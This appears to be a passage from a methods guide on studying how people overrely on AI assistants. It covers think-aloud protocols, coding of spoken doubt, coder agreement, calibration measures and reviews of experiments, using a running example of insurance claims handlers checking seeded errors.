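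That rate may be lower than in ordinary work, because deciding first is a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that such steps reduce overreliance. One solution is to ask only a random half of the handlers for a first answer. That half shows how often handlers switch from their first answer, and the other half shows how often they accept errors in the usual workflow.

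### The replay interview

After the last task, the researcher plays back parts of the recording and asks a neutral question about each, such as "What were you thinking when this answer came up?" The researcher should stop at the same points for everyone, including some where the assistant's answer was correct. If the researcher stops only at mistakes, participants will realise this and start to defend themselves.

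Asking participants "Did you notice the warning?" tells them there was one, and even a "no" is unreliable. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes experiments in which participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line also appeared, and the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual. In the first experiment, 28.6% said no, yet when told that there had been a line on the left or the right, 63.6% of them picked the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, 7.2% of participants who had been shown no extra object said they had noticed something.

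People may have said no because they doubted what they saw, or weren't sure it counted as unusual. A claims handler has another reason to say no, since "yes" would mean admitting they saw a warning and ignored it.

If the question comes between tasks, it also spoils the rest of the session, because the handler now knows to look for warnings. For this reason, each participant in the red-line experiments could provide only one usable trial. But questioning does not make everyone vigilant. The Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing* describes an experiment by Ward and Scholl in which about half the participants missed an unexpected object. Almost a third of these people also missed a later one, even though the researchers had asked about such objects several times by then.

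To ask about a signal directly, a researcher should wait until the end of the session and offer a choice: "One answer gave two different figures for the excess. Was it the burst pipe or the stolen bicycle?" Half of the participants would see the contradiction in the burst pipe claim and half in the stolen bicycle claim, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The result is informative only for a group, because any one person may have guessed. The red-line study and its follow-ups had about 25,000 participants, so a sample of 24 handlers could reveal only a very large effect.

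### Five explanations for the same click

The table lists five possible reasons why a handler sends out the wrong excess, with a remark that would point to each reason and a comparison that would test it.

| Explanation | What the handler might say | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the system | "The policy says £500, but the system must have a newer version." | The same answers, presented as a colleague's |
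| Lack of knowledge | "I don't know which of these sections covers a burst pipe." | The same claims, without the assistant |
| Confirmation bias | "£250, as I thought. And there's a £250 on this page." | A search of the policy before the answer appears |
| Sensible saving of effort | "It's not worth digging out the policy for this." | The same answers, with the policy one click away |
| A different idea of what counts as correct | "It's near enough for a first letter." | The same claims, with a written standard for a correct answer |

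The remarks can suggest an explanation but not confirm it, because a handler who says the policy was too much trouble to find may have thought of this only after deciding. Each explanation therefore also needs a comparison group.

Telling one group of handlers that the answers come from a colleague tests whether handlers defer to automation or to advice in general. Both groups should hear the same accuracy figure, for example that nine answers in ten are right, because otherwise a difference between them could reflect sensible beliefs about which source is more reliable. If handlers accept the same errors from a colleague, they may still be too trusting, but calling this automation bias would be misleading.

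Lyell and colleagues show why a comparison without AI is important. Each student worked through nine cases, three with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with no alerts. In the cases with incorrect alerts, the software did not flag the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. Students missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of these cases and in 49.1% of the cases with no alerts, so about 29 percentage points of the omission errors can be attributed to the faulty software. The rest would probably have happened anyway, because the students didn't know enough or didn't look hard enough. Lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the larger gap in commission errors. Students left out the safe drug in 64.3% of cases when the software wrongly warned against it, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts.

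Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. It overlaps with automation bias when the belief came from the AI, but a handler can also accept the assistant's answer of £250 because it matches their own first guess. Researchers can separate these cases by comparing how a handler responds to wrong answers that match their first guess and to wrong answers that contradict it. A handler who accepts only the wrong answers that match their guess is not simply deferring to the assistant.

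The written standard, such as "the excess must match the policy exactly", also reminds people to check. A less intrusive test is to show handlers the error after the session and ask, "Knowing this, would you still send the letter?" Those who say yes didn't regard the answer as wrong, unless they said it to save face. Checking users' standards matters even more with agents, because those standards can shift while users work.

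### When skipping a check makes sense

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that overreliance can be a strategic choice, in which people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against its cost. This can be put as a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. A user who doesn't check expects to lose *p* × *L*. A user who checks pays *c* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because some errors slip past. Checking therefore pays when

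*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a handler checks an answer by finding and reading the policy, which takes 3 minutes and reveals 60% of errors, and each error that gets through takes 30 minutes to fix. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 30 = 0.9 minutes on average, which is less than the 3 minutes it takes. A handler who never checks will pass on every wrong answer but still spend less time overall than one who always checks. If the chance of error is 40%, a check saves 7.2 minutes on average, more than twice the time it takes. The break-even point is a chance of error of about 17%.

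A visible signal can make an answer worth checking when it otherwise wouldn't be. Imagine 2,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A broken link appears in 38 of the wrong answers and 57 of the 1,900 correct ones, so 40% of the 95 answers with a broken link are wrong. Skipping the check is reasonable when nothing looks odd, but a handler who sees the broken link and still doesn't check loses more than 4 minutes on average. Failing to respond to a signal is therefore better evidence of automation bias than skipping checks in general.

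Moray and Inagaki made a related objection in 2000, which Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes in discussing aviation accidents. They argued that calling an operator complacent blames them for failing to detect signals. Researchers can use the calculation to assess whether looking harder would have been worthwhile before they call anyone complacent.

Real checks also vary in depth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how thoroughly to verify an output. Light checks catch obvious errors, while deeper ones, such as redoing the calculation or consulting an expert, take increasing effort. A quick look can be worthwhile when a full check is not. If a 10-second glance down the answer finds just 20% of errors, it saves 18 seconds on average, even when only 5% of answers are wrong. So under this model, a handler is justified in not opening the policy, but not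 in failing to read the last line of the answer.

A handler may still ignore a signal for reasons other than automation bias. They may know that half the links in the policy archive are broken, so a broken link means little. They may also have nothing to lose by getting the excess wrong in a laboratory, and when *L* is zero, no check is worth making. Researchers can restore some of the stakes by paying a bonus for correct answers.

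The confidence rating helps here too. Suppose two handlers both mention the broken link and accept the answer, but one rates it 95% likely to be correct and the other 60%. The first has underestimated the risk, perhaps because they trust the assistant too much. The second has judged the risk about right and decided not to act on it, which suggests that checking seemed too slow or the error too minor. If the policy were one click away, the second handler would be more likely to start checking.

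### Confirmation bias in people who judge model answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether people can tell when a language model is wrong about subjects they don't know well. Both used two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

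In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, three of which the model, GPT-3.5, had answered correctly in advance. They first gave their own answer with a probability, then questioned the model freely and answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before they began. After the conversation, the probability participants gave to the model's original answer rose from about 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answer every time.

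Reading arguments for both sides did not improve accuracy overall. It improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, where confirmation bias would do the most harm, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The experiment also shows that a live chatbot may not present a seeded error consistently. Participants reached the right answer 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model had supported the correct option during the conversation, so there was no error to catch. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several questions. A study that needs every participant to see the same error should use saved outputs.

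The second experiment did so. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, each with a written answer from GPT-4. They moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. The freelancers recorded their screens and were asked to move the slider whenever they found something that changed their mind, so the video would show what had changed it. A think-aloud study could easily use the same method.

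The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, and always agreeing with the model would have scored 75%. On average, the research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. The same happened with a second wave of participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer to 45 of the questions.

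Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. The jump after reading the model's answer can be explained without it, because it is reasonable to lean towards a source that is usually right. The further rise after research is harder to justify, because evidence should on average lower people's confidence in a wrong answer if they read it well. Saving effort is an unlikely cause, since participants were paid to spend 20 minutes on each question.

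Lack of knowledge is a more serious rival explanation. The questions that GPT-4 got wrong may be ones where the available web pages mislead people too, and a beginner in Lojban can easily misread a grammar guide. An extra group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who saw the model's answers. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two scored 50% and 58%. Unless the top two already knew these subjects, good evidence was available to people who looked for it. If most people in the larger group ended up agreeing with the model, that would also explain why their scores varied less. But the researchers did not assign the ten people at random, and ten is too few for a firm conclusion.

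The experiment also can't separate confirmation bias from automation bias, because nobody saw the same answers presented as the work of a human expert. A follow-up could randomly attribute the answers to an AI assistant or a human expert, and have some participants do their research before seeing any answer. Unlike the slider, thinking aloud during the search would show whether people who became surer of a wrong answer had found contrary evidence and explained it away, or had searched only for pages that agreed.

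## Turning recordings into measures

If 24 claims handlers each work for an hour, the researchers have 24 hours of speech and screen video. To turn this into data, they transcribe the speech, cut it into segments, match the segments to events on the screen, and code what each segment shows. Mistakes in these steps can hide doubt that a handler expressed or record doubt that the handler never had.

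### Transcription

Speech recognition software saves days of typing, but much of it leaves out fillers such as "um" and "uh". A handler's "It's, um, 250?" may appear in the transcript as "It's 250." *UMAI* (2026) reports that the recogniser Qwen3-ASR wrote 713 fillers for English recordings that contained 3,072. In a dataset for studying hesitancy, only 7% of the transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained any filler, according to *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026).

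Researchers can recover some of the hesitation from timestamps. When Whisper drops an "um", a gap remains between chunks of text, and *Affective Marker Fusion* uses these gaps to measure pauses, including those just before a word of contrast. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that keeps the fillers and times each word more accurately. Someone should still correct the transcript against the video, as two coders did in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of people who asked chatbots about health. Fillers alone are weak evidence of doubt, because people also say "um" while they read or look for a button.

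### Segments and screen events

Researchers divide transcripts into segments in several ways. In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning*, Ren, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied students who thought aloud while learning mathematics or biology. Their coders used the smallest segments that made sense out of context and gave each at most one code. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* treated each complete thought, such as a subject with a verb, as a segment. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) combined everything a student said between two logged actions, such as an attempt at a problem and a request for a hint, into one segment.

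Short segments work better for coding doubt. A coder should split "That's odd, but never mind" because it contains both a doubt and a decision to ignore it. But a handler may notice a problem in one sentence and decide what to do about it half a minute later, so researchers need the whole episode to code what happened to a seeded error, from when the answer appears to when the handler sends a figure.

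Coders also need to know what was on the screen. "That doesn't look right" could refer to the assistant's answer, the policy or the customer's story. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians using AI information, marked in the transcripts when participants engaged with each piece of information on the screen. Timestamps can help with this if the recording and the log share a clock. But people often speak a few seconds after they see something and may have opened another page by then, so coders should watch the video before deciding what a remark refers to.

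### Five outcomes for a seeded error

In this example, the wrong answer gives an excess of £250 in its first line and the correct £500 in its last, which the handler has to scroll down to see. The episode can end in five ways. The right-hand column gives counts from an invented study with 24 verdicts on similar wrong answers.

| Outcome | What the recording shows | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Signal never opened | The handler sends £250 without scrolling down | 6 |
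| Opened but not registered | The last line is on screen, but nothing the handler says or does shows that they took it in | 5 |
| Registered and dismissed | "It says 500 down here. I'll go with 250." | 5 |
| Checked but error missed | The handler opens the policy, reads the wrong section and sends £250 | 2 |
| Error caught | The handler finds £500 in the policy and sends that | 6 |

Handlers accepted 18 of the 24 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 75%. In six of those cases nobody scrolled down, so moving the last line to the top might help.

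The denominator for each rate should include only cases where the behavior was possible. Handlers opened 18 signals and registered 13 of them (5 + 2 + 6), or 72%. They dismissed 5 of those 13, or 38%. Dividing the five dismissals by all 24 wrong answers would give 21%, which fails to separate people who dismissed a signal from people who never saw one.

Coders need some rules for difficult cases:

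- Researchers should decide in advance how long a signal must be on screen to count as opened. Without eye tracking, they can't tell whether the handler looked at it.
- An action can show that a handler registered a signal. Scrolling to the last line and immediately opening the policy is good evidence, unless the handler opens the policy for every claim anyway.
- A handler may reject the answer from memory without ever seeing the signal. Researchers should count these cases separately, because including them under "error caught" would inflate the registration rate.

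Some handlers counted under "opened but not registered" may have noticed the conflict without mentioning it, so the true registration rate could be higher than 72%.

The sample is also small. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler methods when there are few cases. For a proportion *p* out of *n* cases, its 95% limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

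For 13 out of 18, this gives about 49% to 88%. For 5 out of 13, it gives about 18% to 64%, so the study can't show whether handlers dismiss few or most of the signals they register.

Even these intervals are too narrow if some verdicts come from the same person, because a handler who dismisses one signal is more likely to dismiss the next. If six handlers opened three signals each, and the correlation between one handler's responses is 0.3, the 18 cases carry about as much information as 11 independent ones (18 / (1 + 2 × 0.3)). The interval for registration then widens to about 43% to 90%. Researchers can allow for this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people differ, or by resampling whole participants instead of single verdicts. Neither method works well with six people, so recruiting more handlers is usually better than giving each one more claims.

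### Spoken doubt and certainty

A separate set of codes records how sure people say they are. Each code should include what they are sure or unsure about.

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Doubt about this answer | "250 looks low for a burst pipe." |
| Doubt about the system | "It gets these wrong sometimes." |
| Doubt about oneself | "I never remember how these exclusions work." |
| Certainty about this answer | "Yes, it's definitely 250." |
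| Certainty attributed to the system | "It sounds sure." |
| Unclear hedge | "I think I'd send this one." |

A remark can show that a handler registered a signal only if it expresses doubt about this particular answer and fits what was on the screen. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies* similarly used separate labels for people who were unsure how to describe their symptoms and people who were unsure how to evaluate the chatbot's response. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the code for uncertainty covered doubt about the patient's state, so its frequency is a poor measure of how much the clinicians doubted the AI.

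Hedges are difficult to code because people use them for several purposes. In "I think his feet were blue", an example from *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024), the speaker avoids fully committing to the claim. A hedge can also spare the listener embarrassment. A student tutoring a classmate might be quite certain of the method and still say "I think you have to add ten to both sides", an example from *You might think about slightly revising the title* (2023). That paper also cites research on students who hedge to avoid embarrassment themselves if they turn out to be wrong.

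People may hedge out of politeness or habit as well as doubt. A claims handler who says "I think this might be wrong" may be politely pointing out an obvious mistake by the researcher's AI assistant, and "I think it's 250" may be a habit of speech. Coders can treat a hedge as doubt when something else supports that reading, such as a reason, a check or a changed answer. They should also compare it with how the same person talks about easy claims, since some people often say "I think" even when they are sure.

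Tone of voice is an imperfect guide to how confident a speaker is. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) had 20 people complete sentences by choosing a word or phrase and reading the result aloud. The speakers rated their own certainty from 1 to 5, and five listeners rated how certain they sounded. The two ratings correlated at only 0.42. In 41% of the 600 recordings, the speaker sounded more than one point surer than they said they were, and in 8% they sounded more than one point less sure. These speakers were reading set sentences, so they could not say "I'm guessing", as someone thinking aloud can. Still, coders who rely on how a handler sounds will probably miss a good deal of doubt, which is a reason to collect confidence ratings as well.

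### Agreement between coders

Two coders should independently code some of the same material, ideally without knowing which answers were wrong, because a coder who knows that a handler accepted an error may hear doubt in an ordinary pause. The reading study double-coded 20% of its material, and some studies double-code all of theirs.

The percentage of segments on which coders agree can be misleading when a code is rare. Suppose that each of two coders marks 10 out of 100 segments as doubt, and that they agree on 6 of these. They also agree on 86 segments without doubt, so their overall agreement is 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that chance would produce:

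κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two coders who each marked 10% of the segments at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. If they actually agreed on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers can also calculate positive agreement, which leaves out the segments that neither coder marked. If both coders marked the same 6% of the segments, positive agreement is 2 × 6 / (10 + 10) = 60%.

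Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real transcripts. Kappa between their human coders was 0.65 in mathematics and 0.66 in biology. The coders nearly always agreed that a code did not apply (negative agreement was 0.998 in both subjects), but agreed much less often that one did (positive agreement was 0.65 in mathematics and 0.67 in biology).

Agreement also varies between codes. In *Understanding Gaming the System*, kappa ranged from 0.77 for carrying out a plan to 1.00 for realising an error. A study of AI users should report agreement for each code, and especially for the distinction between "not registered" and "dismissed", because a high average could hide frequent disagreement there.

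Training doesn't guarantee high agreement. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three coders went through three rounds of practice and discussion but reached a Jaccard similarity (the codes that coders share divided by all the codes that any of them used) of only 0.52 on messages that could receive several codes. Some teams settle every disagreement by discussion and calculate no statistic, as in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies*. This may produce careful codes, but readers can't tell how often the coders disagreed at first. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the codes are correct, because coders can share a mistake, such as treating every "I guess" as doubt.

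### Measuring calibration

In the invented study, handlers also judged 36 correct answers and accepted 33 of them. With the 6 errors they caught, that makes 39 right verdicts out of 60, or 65%. The confidence gap is

mean confidence − accuracy.

If the handlers' mean confidence was 85%, the gap is 20 percentage points, which is considerable overconfidence.

The gap is an average, so opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose that a group gives 30 verdicts with 90% confidence and 30 with 50% confidence, and gets 70% right in both sets. The gap is zero, although the ratings are useless for telling good verdicts from bad ones. Expected calibration error avoids this problem by sorting verdicts into groups with similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each:

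ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *N* is the total number of verdicts, and *n*ₖ, *a*ₖ and *c*ₖ are the number of verdicts, accuracy and mean confidence in group *k*. In this example the ECE is 20 points. With only 60 verdicts, researchers should use two or three groups, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy in small groups.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each rating and what happened:

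Brier score = (1 / *N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

The rating *f*ᵢ is a probability between 0 and 1, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If all 60 of the handlers' ratings were exactly 85%, their score would be 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. The Brier score improves both when people are better calibrated and when they are surer when right than when wrong, so a poor score alone doesn't show which of these went wrong.

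All three measures depend on how many errors the researchers put into the task. In the invented study, 40% of the answers were wrong, but at work only 10% are. If the handlers still accepted 92% of the correct answers and caught 25% of the errors at work, 85% of their verdicts would be right, which would match their confidence of 85%. The 20-point gap in the study may therefore show that handlers did not adjust to an unusually bad set of answers, rather than that they are overconfident in their jobs. Researchers should report confidence and accuracy separately for correct and wrong answers, so that readers can redo this calculation for other error rates.

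The confidence rating and the score must also concern the same thing. If the assistant suggests £250 and the policy says £500, a handler who sends £400 is right to reject the suggestion but still sends the wrong figure. If the researcher asked how likely the figure sent was to be right, the handler's answer counts as wrong.

### Ratings that are not probabilities

Many researchers ask participants to rate trust or agreement from 1 to 7 instead of giving a probability. They could convert a 5 to 71% (five sevenths) or 67% (four of the six steps from 1 to 7), and the scale provides no basis for choosing between them. One person's 5 may be another's 6, and the step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 6 to 7. Researchers can use these ratings to compare groups, but they can't subtract accuracy from them to get a confidence gap.

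*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines a response as miscalibrated if the participant missed an error in an AI model's reasoning and gave a high rating for agreement or trust. Each of the 800 online participants saw an image, a short description of a moral situation, and an AI model's reasoning and verdict. Some of the reasoning contained a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants answered "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" and then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. A rating of 5 or more on either scale counted as high.

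| Flaw | Reported an error | Missed it with a high rating | Same measure in the appendix: correct verdict | Same measure in the appendix: wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% | 42% | 35% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% | 11% | 14% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% | 9% | 12% |

The two sets of rates are inconsistent, because each overall rate should lie between the rates for correct and wrong verdicts, and none does. The appendix's confidence intervals also look too narrow for groups of about 100 people. Missing steps rank worst in both sets, so that finding is more reliable than any of the percentages.

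The definition has a weakness too. Someone who misses a flaw in the reasoning but agrees with a correct verdict counts as miscalibrated, even if they rate their trust in the system at 1 and have not accepted a wrong conclusion. People also reported errors in 15.5% of the flawless cases, so some of those who reported a flaw were probably guessing or objecting to the verdict.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged and 40.5% when it was confident, while agreement and trust barely changed. These figures appear to include the flawless cases, where any report was a false alarm, so confident wording may have made people less inclined to report errors in general, not only worse at finding real ones.

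Each person gave only one response, so the study avoids the problem of repeated verdicts. But it asked everyone about errors, which was a cue to look for them.

### A think-aloud study with 640 speakers

Coding by hand has kept most think-aloud studies small. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, tested how much of this work could be automated. They recruited 700 people online to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 of them to think aloud, but not the other 60. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Every 20 seconds, a program measured how much the speakers were talking and told them to speak more if they had been too quiet.

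The researchers transcribed the recordings with Whisper, which sometimes writes "Thank you" when nobody is speaking. They removed transcripts that consisted of such phrases and used a language model to remove others that contained nothing about the task. Another language model then turned each remaining transcript into a graph of the player's search, with sets of available numbers as points and arithmetic steps as the lines between them. A program checked each graph for impossible steps, such as using a number the player no longer had, and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times.

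Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand for comparison. All seven language models they tested agreed with the humans less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best ones came fairly close. The hand coding took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes per person. At that rate, the full set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that agreed best with the humans, coded the full set in under two hours for $74.

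The researchers excluded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the transcript contained nothing relevant, and another 174 because they came from people for whom this was true of at least half their attempts. They removed 39 more because of a technical fault and a repeated practice problem, leaving 4,947 attempts from 541 people. In a study of AI users, similar exclusions could distort the results, because someone who accepts every answer without comment might drop out of the data. Researchers should include these people when calculating the acceptance rate and exclude them only from measures that need speech.

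Speakers solved 49% of the problems that both groups attempted, compared with 53% for the silent group, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.067). They also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking did not change how people approached them. But speaking may still have lowered accuracy by a few points, and the two groups are harder to compare because exclusions based on speech could affect only the speakers.

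Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. The answers alone could not show why, but in the transcripts, 47% of those who failed never tried division aloud. They seem to have overlooked the option rather than made a mistake with it. Other findings depended on which model coded the transcripts. Players did better when they set themselves one intermediate goal, such as making two factors of 24, but this pattern was weaker or disappeared with either of two other models.

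### Coding doubt with a language model

Several newer studies judge automated analysis by whether it helps predict what people do. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* paired 44,038 transcripts with choices between risky options, and language models that read the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic models of decision-making. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) found that transcripts also improved the models of thinking that software generated from people's behaviour. These results show that speech contains useful information, but a model can predict choices well without coding the transcripts well. For example, "Fine, I'll send it" predicts that a handler will accept an answer but doesn't show whether they noticed the contradiction.

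Ren and colleagues tested how accurately language models code students' statements. They gave three models from 2024 a balanced set of 600 statements and asked whether a particular code applied to each. For statements in which students worked through calculations, the models were right 80% of the time in mathematics and 66% in biology. For statements in which students said they did not understand something, accuracy was 85% in mathematics but 53% in biology, barely better than guessing.

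With one set of instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 24 of 25 expressions of doubt from students in mathematics, but only 5 of 25 in biology. The difference seems to come from how the students expressed doubt. In mathematics they used phrases such as "I'm confused" and "I have no idea", while in biology they mixed doubt with reasoning, as in "I'm guessing from the example they have here". People checking AI answers are likely to sound more like the biology students, because their doubts concern particular facts. Newer models may well do better, but researchers would need to test them on this kind of speech.

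Even the error rates from the mathematics result would produce too many false positives in a real transcript, where doubt is rarer. Claude wrongly found doubt in 3 of the 25 statements that expressed none (12%). If 50 of 1,000 segments expressed doubt, a coder with these error rates would find 48 of them and wrongly mark another 114. A person would have to review all 162 marked segments before anyone counted them.

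Arithmetic is easier to code than a remark like "Hmm, 250" because software can check it. Wurgaft and colleagues could automatically reject a graph if a step used a number that was not available, but no such rule exists for the remark. To code it, a person or model needs information about what was on the screen, what the handler had just said, how they usually talk and ideally how they said it. In preliminary tests, Ren and colleagues got the best results by including the five previous statements, but adding a description of the task or course made no significant difference. For AI users, the answer on the screen is probably the most important addition. Researchers should leave out whether the handler accepted it, so that the model doesn't infer doubt from the outcome.

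Before using a model, researchers should test it on transcripts that people have already coded. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) required a kappa above 0.61 on this test before a model could enter the main evaluation. *What do you say?* (2025) set the threshold at 0.7 for coding interviews with GPT-4o, and had a human handle the four codes that failed. It also ran the model three times and took the majority answer, which reduces random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time. Ren and colleagues found that 18 codings of the same statement, from different models and instructions, tended to be right or wrong together.

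A model that passes the test for one kind of task may fail on another. *Large Language Models Generalize SRL Prediction to New Languages* found that automated coding of students' speech carried over to new languages within a subject, but not to new subjects. An insurer that had tested automated coding on water-damage claims would at least need to retest it before using it on calls about medical cover.

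Researchers can also test whether the codes respond to a known change in how people think. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* did this with choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Participants in one experiment received instructions on how to decide, and the language models' ratings of their speech reflected the resulting shift in strategy. To test a code for doubt, researchers could warn some handlers that the assistant has been unreliable that week, then check whether the model detects more doubt in their recordings than in those of handlers who saw the same answers without the warning.

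## How people notice signs of error in chat answers

Think-aloud studies can suggest what makes people doubt a chatbot's answer, but a small one can't show how much each reason matters. To address this, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran two studies for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first listened to 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT and identified features of its answers that seemed to affect reliance. They then tested those features on 308 other people.

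### Sixteen people with ChatGPT

In June 2024, each of the 16 participants joined a video call and used ChatGPT with GPT-4o to answer three questions. One tested general knowledge, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. One concerned health or law, and one was a math problem. Participants could ask follow-up questions and open any sources ChatGPT supplied, but they could not search the web themselves. They rated their confidence in each final answer from 1 to 7.

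| ChatGPT's first answer | Participant's final answer | Cases | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agreed with it | 33 | 5.97 |
| Correct | Disagreed | 1 | 4.5 |
| Wrong | Agreed with it | 9 | 6.15 |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 4 | 5.61 |
| No answer | Wrong | 1 | 2 |

Participants accepted 9 of the 13 wrong answers and were about as confident in them as in the correct ones. Nine cases are too few to conclude that people were surer when they were wrong. The acceptance rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 87%, even before accounting for some cases coming from the same participant.

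Participants then answered the same three questions again with a list of suggested prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong." In 44 of 47 repeats they gave the same answer as before, and in the other three they moved from a wrong answer to a correct one. Yet their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they were surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, but this is weak evidence because a model can repeat a mistake.

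### What participants said about the answers

People accepted most of the wrong answers. The counts don't show what people were responding to, but from the recordings and interviews, Kim and colleagues identified explanations, inconsistencies and sources as the main influences.

Participants liked explanations. P14 said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer, and P11 thought one explanation was good enough to hand in as homework. In another task, P11 rejected ChatGPT's answer because ChatGPT had been inconsistent on simple questions. P8 wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, and saw that the car's date changed from 2008 to 2006 between responses. P8 then asked about individual facts over three more rounds and reached the correct answer.

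When participants checked the sources for a wrong answer, they usually avoided the error. Over both rounds, they answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT's answer was wrong, and they had checked sources in 7 of these cases. For example, P2 first accepted an answer that relied on the wrong size for a Go board, then found the mistake by checking. Participants checked sources 30 times in all, and in 4 of these cases they still accepted a wrong answer. Those who checked may also have been more careful in other ways, so the sources may not fully explain why they avoided errors.

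P8's extra questions are good evidence that P8 had noticed the conflict on the screen, because they followed directly from it. P14's comment is weaker evidence because it is a general theory about their own trust, closer to what Ericsson and Simon call Level 3. The researchers also encouraged some of the interest in sources. They asked participants who were not thinking aloud what would give them more confidence, and one of the suggested prompts asked for "supporting sources". ChatGPT supplied sources in 17 of 48 cases in the first round and in 30 cases in the second, after participants had seen the suggestions.

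The published results also don't include what participants noticed in each of the nine wrong answers they accepted in the first round. Some may have dismissed a contradiction, while others may have seen nothing odd. Coding each case with the five-outcome scheme would distinguish these two possibilities.

Nine participants thought that ChatGPT's responses described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. The interviews revealed this belief, which the answers and ratings could not have shown. Several participants got this impression from step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. P12, who knew more about language models, said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". A written derivation can look sound without being a record of how the model produced the answer, and someone who mistakes it for one has an extra reason to trust the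 answer.

### Testing the remarks in an experiment

Kim and colleagues ran their preregistered experiment online in August 2024. Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious assistant. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants did not find out which. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both an explanation and links.

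| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Mean confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

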